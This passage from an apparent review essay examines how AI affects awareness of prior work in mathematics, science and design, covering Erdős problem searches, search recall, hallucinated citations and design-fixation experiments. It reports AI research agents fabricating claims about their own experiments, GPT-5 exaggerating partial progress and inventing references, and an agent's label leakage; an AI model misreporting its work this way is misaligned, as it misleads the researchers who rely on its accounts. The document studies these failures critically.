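Outside mathematics, it is harder to separate poor use of earlier work from other faults. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The scientists knew of no published versions of these follow-ups. Nine AI agents with internet access then attempted each one, producing 135 papers. An automated judge running on GPT-6-Astra graded the papers against requirements that the scientists had reviewed and edited.

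The judge found that 63 of the 135 papers (47%) failed requirements on literature or originality. These included 34 of the 45 papers by agents built on models with downloadable weights and 29 of the 90 by other agents. Only 2 of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers failed, but GPT-6-Astra was also the judge. A paper could fail for discussing earlier work too thinly, so these figures are not rates of copying.

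The study's better-known finding is that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, which mostly caught false claims about the agents' own work, such as experiments they never ran or numbers that contradicted their records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, analysed the same papers and found many "misattributed" numbers, meaning numbers taken from the wrong experiment, not ideas taken from other people. They also had a second AI judge repeat the integrity check on 30 papers, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. The results on literature and originality could also depend on the choice of judge.

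The automated judge and a human expert disagreed about how one paper discussed prior work. The paper presented an agent's new method for describing the surroundings of an atom in simulations of metals. The expert complained that the paper summarised earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because it compared the new method with several others by name. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts still have to judge whether a paper builds on earlier work or merely cites it.

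### People reinvent things too

In 1994 *Diabetes Care* published a paper by Mary Tai on calculating the area under a curve of blood sugar readings. The method joins neighbouring readings with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips below them. For readings of 5, 9 and 7 taken an hour apart, the area is (5 + 9)/2 + (9 + 7)/2 = 15. This is the trapezoidal rule, which calculus students learn in their first year, and readers wrote to the journal to say so.

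No AI was involved. Millions of people knew the trapezoidal rule, but the journal had apparently not asked anyone who recognised it. As with the olympiad problem, the answer was common knowledge in a field other than the reviewers' own.

Erdős himself sometimes overlooked earlier work. His problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem he had published with Donald Newman before he posed it. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall contains a counterexample to problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

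Feng and colleagues nonetheless say that, in their experience, human results now very rarely repeat earlier work in the way many AI solutions to Erdős problems have. They suggest that these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. On this view, people also rediscover easy results but seldom announce them, and the AI solutions get attention because the problems are associated with Erdős.

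That explanation is plausible, but they base their claim about human results on experience rather than a count, and mathematicians can remember only the repetitions that somebody noticed.

### Scarce specialists or lost knowledge?

In all these mathematical cases, the outcome depended on a few people with the right knowledge. Van Doorn recognised his own construction, Miller recognised his own argument, and number theorists traced the ideas in the unit distance proof. Gupta and Pruthi likewise relied on specialists to find the sources of AI-written research proposals.

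These cases don't show that using AI made anyone less knowledgeable. Most of the mathematicians who first sorted Aletheia's answers worked outside their own areas, so they may never have known the relevant papers. Nobody has reported what the people who prepared OpenAI's manuscripts knew before they started using AI. The reviewers of Tai's paper, who delegated nothing to AI, missed something much better known.

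Delegation may still have contributed, because people often come across earlier work while reading to solve a problem. Someone working on problem 1089 by hand would probably have found the 1983 sequel and then the 1981 paper that answers the question. Aletheia went through 700 problems in a week without anyone doing that reading, so the team had to search the literature separately afterwards. People who skip that search will miss more prior work even if they have forgotten nothing.

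The amount of checking needed is also growing much faster than the number of specialists. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts covering 372 families of results, about half of them unverified. If searching the literature took one day per family, one person would need about a year and a half of working days to cover the whole set, and no single mathematician knows enough to check them all.

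## Handing the literature search to AI

There are too few specialists to compare every AI-written result with earlier work, so it makes sense to have AI search the literature as well. AI can find papers that experts have overlooked for decades. But when a search finds nothing, the user needs field awareness to judge whether no relevant work exists or the search missed it.

### GPT-5 and the forgotten solutions

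The best evidence for AI search comes from the Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) describes how the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who works at OpenAI, used GPT-5 in October 2025 to look for published solutions to every problem listed as open in Bloom's database. At the end of that month, 685 of the database's 1,105 problems were open. The two mathematicians gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution or significant partial progress even though the problem was labelled open.

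The search found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. The references were generally accurate and easy to check. Sawhney and Sellke saw no cases where GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a solution, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has been cited about 700 times. A person would need a very long time to find the citing paper that answers it, but GPT-5 Pro found it on the first attempt.

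For problem 750, GPT-5 also supplied a missing step, which an ordinary web search could not have done. The problem asks for a large group of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper with a slightly different goal, splitting nearly all the points into two groups with no links inside either group. If that works for 90 of 100 points, the larger group has at least 45, which partly answers Erdős's question.

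Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's Kevin Weil then described these as "previously unsolved" problems that GPT-5 had solved. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. The post was removed and OpenAI staff apologised, as Nusca recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Readers who knew how Bloom used "open" could see the mistake at once, but others could not tell a forgotten solution from a new one.

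There may also be no literature search at all. Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary tale from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several faulty arguments, GPT-5 proved a lower limit, and the researchers then found a construction that matched it exactly. They were excited to have settled a question that had interested them for years, but later learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier.

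When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. The paper may not have come up at first because they had asked for an answer rather than for earlier work.

### Where a search loses papers

In a typical AI literature search, the system turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves candidate papers from an index, ranks them, reads the most promising ones and writes a summary. Relevant work can drop out at each step.

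The queries tend to use the same words as the question. Problem 515 is about entire functions, but the 1984 paper that solves it is about subharmonic functions, a more general kind. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for the terms in the question would probably miss it.

Retrieval works by keyword, by embedding or by both. A keyword search returns documents that contain the words in the query. An embedding search turns the query and each document into vectors, as Huang and colleagues did with code, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest. This can find a paper that uses different words from the query. However, a single vector for a whole paper mostly reflects its main subject, so a side remark barely affects it. Christian Pommerenke solved problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the paper's review in the database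 MathSciNet did not mention it. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper, written in German.

Neither method can return a paper that is missing from the index, perhaps because nobody has scanned it or it is behind a paywall.

The system then ranks the papers it found and may keep only the top 20 or 50. If the ranking takes citations into account, a little-known paper can be dropped even when it answers the question exactly.

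A system that reads only abstracts or short excerpts will miss results that appear later in a document. For example, one survey links the 1984 paper to problem 515 on page 27 of 256. Recognising the answer can also take mathematical work. To confirm that the 1984 paper solved the problem, Sawhney and Sellke had to check that its definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough, and GPT-5 pointed them to the relevant passages.

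Finally, the summary may leave out papers that the system found and read. GPT-5 overcame several of these obstacles in the Erdős search, so they are not fixed limits, but users seldom know which ones affected a particular search.

### Search recall

Search recall is the share of relevant prior work that a search finds. For example, a question might have 40 relevant papers. The index contains 36 of them, the queries retrieve 27, the ranking keeps 20, the system identifies 15 as relevant, and the summary includes 12. Recall is then 12/40, or 30%.

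If the summary names 15 papers, 12 of them relevant, its precision is 12/15, or 80%. The user can check precision by opening the 15 papers, but recall also depends on the 28 relevant papers that the user hasn't seen.

Someone with field awareness can estimate recall by looking for papers they already know. If they can think of ten relevant papers and the summary includes three, recall is probably around 30%. A newcomer doesn't know enough papers to do this. Someone who knows only the famous papers might find seven out of ten and conclude that recall is about 70%, which is probably too high because famous papers are the easiest to find.

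A second search is of limited help in checking the first, because the overlap between them gives no information about papers that neither tool can reach. Suppose that both tools can reach only the same 20 of the 40 papers. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 appear in both lists. The usual estimate of the total, which assumes that the searches are independent, would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 papers. The user would then put the recall of the first search at 12/20, or 60%, when it is actually 12/40, or 30%.

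The Erdős problems allow a rough check on GPT-5's recall. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the remaining open problems in December 2025, nine turned out to have been solved already. One solution had appeared online only in November. If GPT-5's search covered the other eight problems and their solutions were available by October, it found at most 10 of 18 existing solutions, a recall of 56% or less. This is similar to the performance of the automated plagiarism detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tested. However, the eight solutions were probably harder to find than average, since one was in a school competition. Current models may also do better.

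Bloom, Terence Tao and others have since begun posting failed AI searches on the database's website. Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to appear in the published literature. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's recall. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that a published solution exists, a failed search with 90% recall reduces it to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. With 50% recall, the chance is still 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

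### A volunteer's check on problem 728

People still do some of this checking themselves. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument and Aristotle had formalised it in Lean. The forum participant KoishiChan then searched for an earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but found none this time, according to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

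A failed search by someone with this record is better evidence of novelty than one by a newcomer. However, Sothanaphan does not say which tools KoishiChan used, so KoishiChan may have used AI in the search.

Forum participants also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published a closely related paper in 2015. He replied that a modified version of his argument, using a lemma identical to one in Sothanaphan's account of the AI proof, should give a similar result, and he soon wrote this up. A search of published papers could not have found that reply. It suggests that the result was new but that a specialist could have proved it easily, which helps in judging how much credit the AI deserves.

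### What researchers read and cite

AI search could also change what checkers know by changing what they read. If the tools keep suggesting the same famous papers, researchers may see less of everything else.

Language models seem to suggest highly cited papers disproportionately often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references suggested by ten models in four fields. The references that were real had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields overall. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which about 90% of GPT-4o's real suggestions were among the 10% most cited papers in their field. But GPT-4o was working from memory, and a model that searches the web might suggest a different mix of papers.

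The preference also depends on why a paper is cited. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared six models' citations with those human authors had made in the same contexts, across more than 1,700 papers on language processing. The models leaned towards highly cited work when a citation supported a claim, and their lean towards older work was strongest when a citation drew a contrast.

A competent reviewer already knows the famous papers. A tool that favours highly cited work is least useful for finding obscure sources like the 1972 oxide and the Bannais' 1981 remark.

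However, using AI doesn't necessarily narrow what researchers read. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 246 million views and downloads of preprints. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, the rate at which people arriving from Bing opened books rose by 26.3% relative to people arriving from Google. They also opened slightly newer and less cited work.

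The reference lists supported the same conclusion. Authors who had started using language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books than comparable authors who had not, and the works they cited were about four months newer on average and no more highly cited. Kusumegi and colleagues detected AI use from the wording of abstracts, so the authors they counted as AI users may include some who used it only for writing. Their data end in June 2024, before the release of AI tools that carry out long searches by themselves.

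These results may be compatible with the models' bias toward famous papers, because Bing's chatbot searched the live web instead of relying on memory, and people choose which suggestions to follow. AI could also give authors more time to read by saving them time on writing.

A January 2026 study in *Nature* did find narrowing, but in the topics that scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, sorted 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 by whether the research used AI. They turned papers into vectors and measured how widely a sample of them spread out. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers, apparently because research that uses AI concentrates on topics with plentiful data.

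"Using AI" here mostly means applying methods such as neural networks to scientific data, and most of the period came before chatbots, so the 4.63% figure is not evidence about handing over a literature search. AI can also widen the range of what researchers study. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one.

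Hao and colleagues also report a finding that bears more directly on field awareness, which is that papers building on the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers building on the same non-AI paper. They also looked at 590 million pairs of papers that cite a common source. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were much more alike than the closest pairs that did, which they interpret as a sign of overlapping work by researchers unaware of one another. That would mean reinvention on a large scale, but there were about ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other, so the closest of them would tend to be more alike by chance. Authors may also know of a similar paper and choose not to cite it.

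None of these studies tested what individual researchers know. A person can cite a paper after seeing only an AI summary, or read widely and cite little of it. In an experiment that Siu and Fok describe, people searched collections of business documents 16% faster with an AI system, with no significant loss of accuracy. Most opened at least one document, perhaps because the system linked each answer to highlighted evidence. Siu and Fok leave open whether people remember the material as well when AI helps them put it together.

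### References to papers that do not exist

When a language model invents a reference, nobody can have read the cited paper, but someone who knows the field may recognise that something is wrong. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, received a notification that a dental journal had cited his work, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that an author of the dental paper blamed a suggestion from a language model, and that the journal has corrected the reference.

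Guruswami and Gopalan had a similar experience. One of GPT-5's faulty answers referred to an online forum where one of them had supposedly asked the same question and received an answer, which they knew had never happened.

Most invented references are harder to recognise because they combine real authors, real journals and familiar title words, so several groups have used software to look for them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, 2026) checked 111 million references in four large archives against databases of known papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers counted only the rise in failures since language models became common. They estimate that authors added 146,932 invented references to these archives in 2025.

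Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues instead tried to identify individual fake references in biomedical papers, as Retraction Watch reported in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

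Other studies have examined fake citations in papers from computing conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered three language-processing conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed fakes that the company GPTZero had found at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined computing education research, including papers from the SIGCSE TS conference.

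| Audit | Publications | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Four archives, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the archive |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 1 in 458 papers in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 65 of about 4,000 publications (1.6%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | About 0.3% of papers in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
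| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS 2025 | 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS | 3 references in 2025, 17 in 2026 |

The audits that cover several years all show the problem growing, but the two largest give very different figures for its size. Both include PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 8,140 invented references entered the archive in August 2025 alone, while ThePrint reports that Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in its open-access part over more than three years.

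Topaz and colleagues probably missed many fake references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* says they scanned 126 million references, but they verified only 97.1 million. Fakes may be more common among the rest, since an invented paper often has no working identifier. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because it could include real papers whose titles a language model had reworded. The true number may well lie between the two estimates.

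Ordinary review catches only some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references remained. Three to five reviewers had passed each of the NeurIPS papers. But editors who look for fakes can find them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political science journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to flag unusual references and checks them by hand.

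This suggests that many reviewers missed the fakes because they did not look, regardless of how well they knew the field. Knowledge may matter more for authors. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the preprint server arXiv, senior authors whose papers had apparently invented references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than senior authors of comparable papers. Inexperienced authors may be less able to spot a fake, but they may also use AI more or have fewer co-authors to check their work. Larger teams did have lower rates of apparent fakes.

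Invented references may become less common as search tools improve. Timothy Gowers writes in Bubeck and colleagues' collection that GPT-5 rarely invents them, and that even an invented one can lead to a useful real paper. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models with web search still invent references.

Software can catch an invented reference by looking up its title, but this check can't detect a relevant paper that was left out. Every reference in a bibliography can be real even though the most important earlier work is missing.

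Even looking up a reference is becoming less reliable, because fake papers are entering the databases. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports on researchers who searched for names that language models often give to imaginary experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can upload documents. Each record has a genuine identifier, and Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index the names without checking that the people exist. An AI search could return one of these papers, and a program that checks only whether the reference exists would accept it, but a specialist might wonder why they had never heard of the author.

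## Design studies: what novices with AI can and cannot judge

Designers look at earlier work to learn from it and to check whether an idea is new. An image generator lets a novice skip this step and still produce a polished design. Experiments provide fairly good evidence of what novices can make with AI, but much less on whether they would recognise when a design already exists.

### What designers learn from precedents

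A precedent is an existing design that a designer studies or compares with their own. For example, students designing a laboratory might first look at ten existing ones. They may see that several architects put the offices along the windows and the shared equipment in the middle, and that one used a glass roof and then had to add blinds. If an AI system later proposes a laboratory with a glass roof, these students will know that the idea is not new and that such a roof can cause glare.

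De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, write that seeing successful designs helps people see which strategies work and build on proven ideas. They also describe a drawback that researchers have documented in online design contests. When entrants can see the leading submissions, entries are better on average but less original than when those submissions are hidden.

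The loss of originality comes from design fixation, the tendency to stay too close to an example one has seen. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, describe experiments by Jansson and Smith, who gave some people a design problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Both groups produced about as many designs, but the group that had seen the example produced designs more like it. People sometimes copy even features that don't suit the task.

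Knowing many precedents can therefore make designers less original but better at judging originality. Designers who sketch their own ideas before looking at precedents can keep some of their originality and still gain some of that judgment.

### How an image generator hides its examples

Image generators learn from millions of pictures and their captions. De Freitas and colleagues compare this training data to a set of examples that the user never sees. Because everyone's requests draw on the same data, users tend to get similar results even when they word their requests differently.

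A student who copies a window from a building on an architecture website can usually name the building, but one who copies a window from a generated image can't, and may not know whether the image closely resembles one building or blends hundreds.

To reduce fixation, De Freitas and colleagues suggest showing designers AI-made variants of successful designs instead of the originals, so that they absorb the composition without copying the look. This might well produce more original work, but it would hide the source even more thoroughly, so designers who saw only the variants would not learn whose design they were building on.

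Generated images also tend to look finished, which makes them hard to develop further. For *Inkspire* (2025), Lin, Kittur and colleagues spent a day with seven professional designers from a large car company. The designers found the images "too complete" and often felt they could only use an image as it was or throw it away. Earlier research suggests that rough or partial examples cause less fixation than detailed ones.

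### An experiment on fixation from 2023

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested whether an image generator helps people depart from an example they have seen. In May 2023 they gave 60 people with some experience in visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A third had no further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use version 4 of the image generator Midjourney.

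Two raters then counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. The results imply that a typical sketch shared 3.3 of the 14 features when participants had no help, 4.6 when they used image search and 4.9 when they used Midjourney. Image search caused almost as much fixation as AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also report that people had fewer and less varied ideas with Midjourney than with no help, though the evidence for this is weaker. The experiment's estimates for both the number and variety of ideas were higher with Midjourney than with image search, although Lin and colleagues summarise it as showing the opposite.

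The example seems to have influenced participants' prompts. Of the 117 prompts they wrote, 57% asked for a robot or chatbot, and 44% of the resulting images showed humanlike robots similar to the example. When an image shared more features with the example, the sketch that followed tended to share more as well (a correlation of 0.56). But the images may not have caused this, since people already set on drawing a robot would both ask for robots and draw them.

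Some participants avoided copying the example but then copied the AI. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney and drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled its pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". The raters could not detect it by counting features shared with the example robot, because a woman's face has few of them. They also could not tell from that count whether Midjourney's pictures resembled somebody's existing avatar.

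### Image generation compared with precedent search

*Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared image generation with the study of precedents. In spring 2024, 36 students from a range of subjects sketched a concept for a research laboratory near their campus at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. They had attended a one-hour introduction to architectural design on an earlier visit. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on a first design without outside help, then had another 30 minutes to revise it. For the revision, half searched ArchDaily, a website that collects real architectural projects, and the others generated images with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. Both groups had to consult at least five designs.

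Four professors and four senior students scored all 72 drawings from 1 to 5 for clarity, detail and how well they communicated the design. The AI group's average rose from 2.82 to 2.90 after revision, while the ArchDaily group's fell from 2.92 to 2.79. The AI group improved by 0.22 points relative to the ArchDaily group, but with so few students this could easily be chance. Both groups found the task about equally demanding.

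Xiao and colleagues then looked separately at novices, defined as the students whose first designs had scored in the lower half. Novices who used AI produced better-rated revisions than novices who used ArchDaily. The more experienced students did about equally well with either tool. This difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

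This is very weak evidence that AI helps novices more. The judges disagreed so much that the reliability of their average scores for the first designs was 0.157, on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency. If skill and rating errors both follow a bell curve, scores this unreliable would put about 63% of students in the correct half by skill, versus 50% by coin toss. Xiao and colleagues also ran the same test on three other outcomes, and four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The researchers call the finding exploratory and advise caution.

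The clearest difference was in confidence. Students rated their agreement with statements such as "I have a good imagination" after each design. The average fell from 3.80 to 3.57 in the AI group and rose from 3.54 to 3.74 in the ArchDaily group. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fall in the AI group, but the rise in the ArchDaily group was almost as large. They suggest that working with a capable generator may lead students to judge their own creativity by a higher standard.

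The judges did not score originality, and Xiao and colleagues did not test what the students knew about existing laboratories afterwards. Most of the ArchDaily users searched for laboratories or academic buildings at least once, so they could see how other architects had handled the same problem. But some of their searches were for details, and one student typed "arches" three times. A short quiz on existing laboratory buildings could have shown whether the ArchDaily users learned more than the AI group.

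DALL-E 3 is now well behind the best image generators. Newer tools would probably help students make better drawings, but that is no particular reason to expect students to learn more about existing buildings.

### Whether novices notice repetition

In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney. They then asked each designer whether the tools had kept producing similar ideas or designs. Seven said yes about ChatGPT and eight about Midjourney. One designer had kept seeing words like "modular" and "adaptive", even when designing a chair based on a yoga ball.

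The question may have prompted some people to agree, but their examples suggest that many had noticed real repetition. Novices can spot it by comparing the AI's outputs with one another. To recognise a chair that a company already sells, they would have to know that chair. Chen and colleagues did not test whether participants could recognise existing chairs.

The repetition is also measurable. Only 2 of the 96 submitted designs showed the chair from the front. In a software comparison of the images, the AI chairs were more alike in shape and colour than 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest. But the 96 designs came from only ten novices, and a design contest attracts products that stand out, so the designs would probably have been more alike than the contest entries even if the novices had drawn them by hand.

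Most participants did little to steer the process, and nearly all pasted ChatGPT's descriptions or prompts into Midjourney unchanged. One designer with six years' experience rejected every idea ChatGPT proposed as too focused on futuristic features such as LED lights, while another with two years' experience passed its ideas on unchanged. Chen and colleagues think experienced designers judge AI output more critically partly because they know more existing designs. That is plausible, but these are individual cases, and experienced designers may also just be more confident in their own ideas.

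### Experiments in which AI increased novelty

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments with results more favourable to AI. In the first, 192 students designed posters promoting a rural county in China. Of the students, 84 were studying design and the rest communication or marketing. Some could use AI only while brainstorming, some only while producing the final poster, some at both stages and some not at all. Three design professionals scored the work from 1 to 7.

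Brainstorming with AI raised novelty scores by 76%, with no clear difference between design students and the others. Students with AI also tried more ideas, which suggests it reduced fixation. The second experiment, with 120 working designers and a newer version of Midjourney, found a larger gain in the novelty of early ideas.

A likely reason the first poster experiment disagrees with the avatar experiment is that the poster designers could build on the generated images directly, while the avatar designers had to draw everything by hand. An elaborate picture may seem more original than a rough sketch. Complexity scores rose even more than novelty scores, and De Freitas and colleagues warn that polished AI output can inflate evaluators' scores. Better technology can't explain the disagreement, because the first poster experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.1, which is no newer than Midjourney's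 version 4.

Like the specialists who rated AI-written research proposals, the judges could also compare the posters only with ones they knew. A poster could therefore have scored high on novelty even if a very similar one already existed.

At the production stage, AI improved the work of students from other subjects, but design students gained little from it and took 57% longer than design students without AI. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* attributes this to "expertise fixation", in which experts hold on to familiar methods that don't fit well with AI. In both experiments, experts who used AI only at this stage made more revisions than those without it.

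Experts may also revise more because they see faults that novices miss, in which case the extra time would partly reflect good judgement. The judges did not give the experts' posters clearly higher scores, which counts against this explanation, but they may not have scored the faults that the experts were correcting.

### Finished-looking work with a hidden error

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people can judge what AI makes for them. Twenty professionals at a large technology company thought aloud while completing a data-analysis task that the company had used in hiring. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes and used the same AI agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

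The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the instructions, it made a mistake called label leakage. For example, it might label people as "leaving" if they work late and attend few meetings, then use their working hours and meetings to predict that label. The model would be right more than 90% of the time, but only because it had learned the agent's own rule, so its accuracy would not measure how well it predicts who actually leaves.

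Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of them submitted one with this fault without noticing it. Only two participants in the whole study spotted or deliberately avoided it, and both were experienced data scientists.

Field awareness should help people catch label leakage, a well-known mistake in data science, but knowledge alone was not enough. Of the six people with high data-science expertise who submitted a model, four missed the fault, as did seven of the nine others. One senior data scientist handed the work to three AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, a failure closer to automation bias than to missing knowledge.

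On average, the novices' work looked about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. But experts correctly answered 51% of the questions about their own work, compared with 22% for novices. Two designers submitted complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding. One of them had asked the agent whether the work included everything the instructions required, but the answer could only reveal missing parts, not false conclusions.

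Participants who trusted AI more also felt more confident in their results, although their results were no better. Some sceptics could not identify problems in the AI's work. One designer who was uneasy about relying on the agent kept reading its output but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. Participants did reasonably well at catching mistakes that were visible in the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who did not use a certain tool. But nobody noticed that its conclusions treated a near-zero correlation as meaningful, which they could have found by comparing the text with the numbers.

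These findings come from one task at one company, and nobody did the main task without AI. The participants who stayed more involved understood their work much better, but they also tended to be more expert, so the experiment can't show how much delegating differently would have changed their understanding. Ma and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recognise earlier work.

### Outsiders who do another profession's work

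*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a field study at IG Group, a British trading company, in which 78 employees used AI to plan and write investing articles for the company's website. The study compared three groups whose usual work differed in how close it was to this task: 12 web analysts, who normally write such articles; 26 marketing employees; and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers.

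| Group | Planning the article (out of 5) | Writing it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

All three groups planned the articles about equally well, but the technology specialists fell behind when writing them. According to Rand, the researchers think planning follows a template, while writing depends more on knowledge of the subject and the craft. AI could give everyone an outline, but the technology specialists may not have known which details to add or which sentences would sound wrong to an investor.

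In the poster experiment, AI helped students from outside design with production too. An image generator can do much of the visual work, and those students may have been closer to the task than the software developers were to financial writing. The marketing specialists at IG wrote almost as well as the analysts. Outsiders from a neighbouring field may therefore need much less help than those from a distant one.

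The IG articles received scores for clarity and competence. A clear article can still repeat one a competitor published last month, and a software developer who doesn't read investing websites probably wouldn't notice.

### A junior designer who nearly matched the experts

The best case for a less experienced designer with AI comes from a study of clothing with built-in sensors, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three designers to place four bend sensors on a tight shirt so that a computer could calculate the wearer's shoulder angles. Good placement requires knowledge of anatomy, fabrics and electronics, and few people have all three.

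Each designer first made a sensor layout alone and revised it up to twice. They then started from a layout by GPT-4.1 and revised it up to twice by giving the model comments, which it turned into new sensor positions. After each attempt, a volunteer wore the shirt and moved his arm, and the designer learned the average error in degrees.

| Designer | First layout alone | Best layout alone | Best revision with AI |
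|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 8 years' experience | 15.6° | 6.3° | 12.8° |
| Intermediate, 4 years | 14.8° | 5.8° | 7.8° |
| Junior, 2 years | 19.2° | 10.1° | 6.9° |

The AI's starting layout had an error of 10.9°, lower than that of any designer's first attempt. The junior designer improved it twice and came within about a degree of the best layout that anyone made alone. The senior designer made it worse and stopped after one revision.

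Their feedback may explain the difference. The junior suggested small changes, such as moving sensors "a bit to chest side", and the model adjusted one or two sensors at a time. The senior specified positions by naming muscles, and the model moved all four sensors at once. The senior's knowledge still helped when the senior worked alone.

The study had only three designers and one wearer, so a larger one could produce quite different results. All three designers worked alone first, so the junior had practised before using AI. The junior had also designed such sensor systems before, and so was not a complete novice. The junior's error was close to the senior's, but that doesn't show that the two chose similar layouts.

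Still, this is a success for AI. The junior did not need expertise to see that an error of 6.9° was better than the first revision's 8.2°. Someone who only wants a shirt that measures shoulder movement may have little reason to care whether the layout is original.

### When measured performance is enough

A good measurement can replace some of the judgement a novice lacks if it is independent of the design. Liu and colleagues compared the shirt's readings with shoulder angles taken from video, so a bad layout could not appear accurate. In the employee study, the agent predicted answers it had invented itself, so its high score was meaningless. A novice who sees a score may not know whether the measurement behind it was independent.

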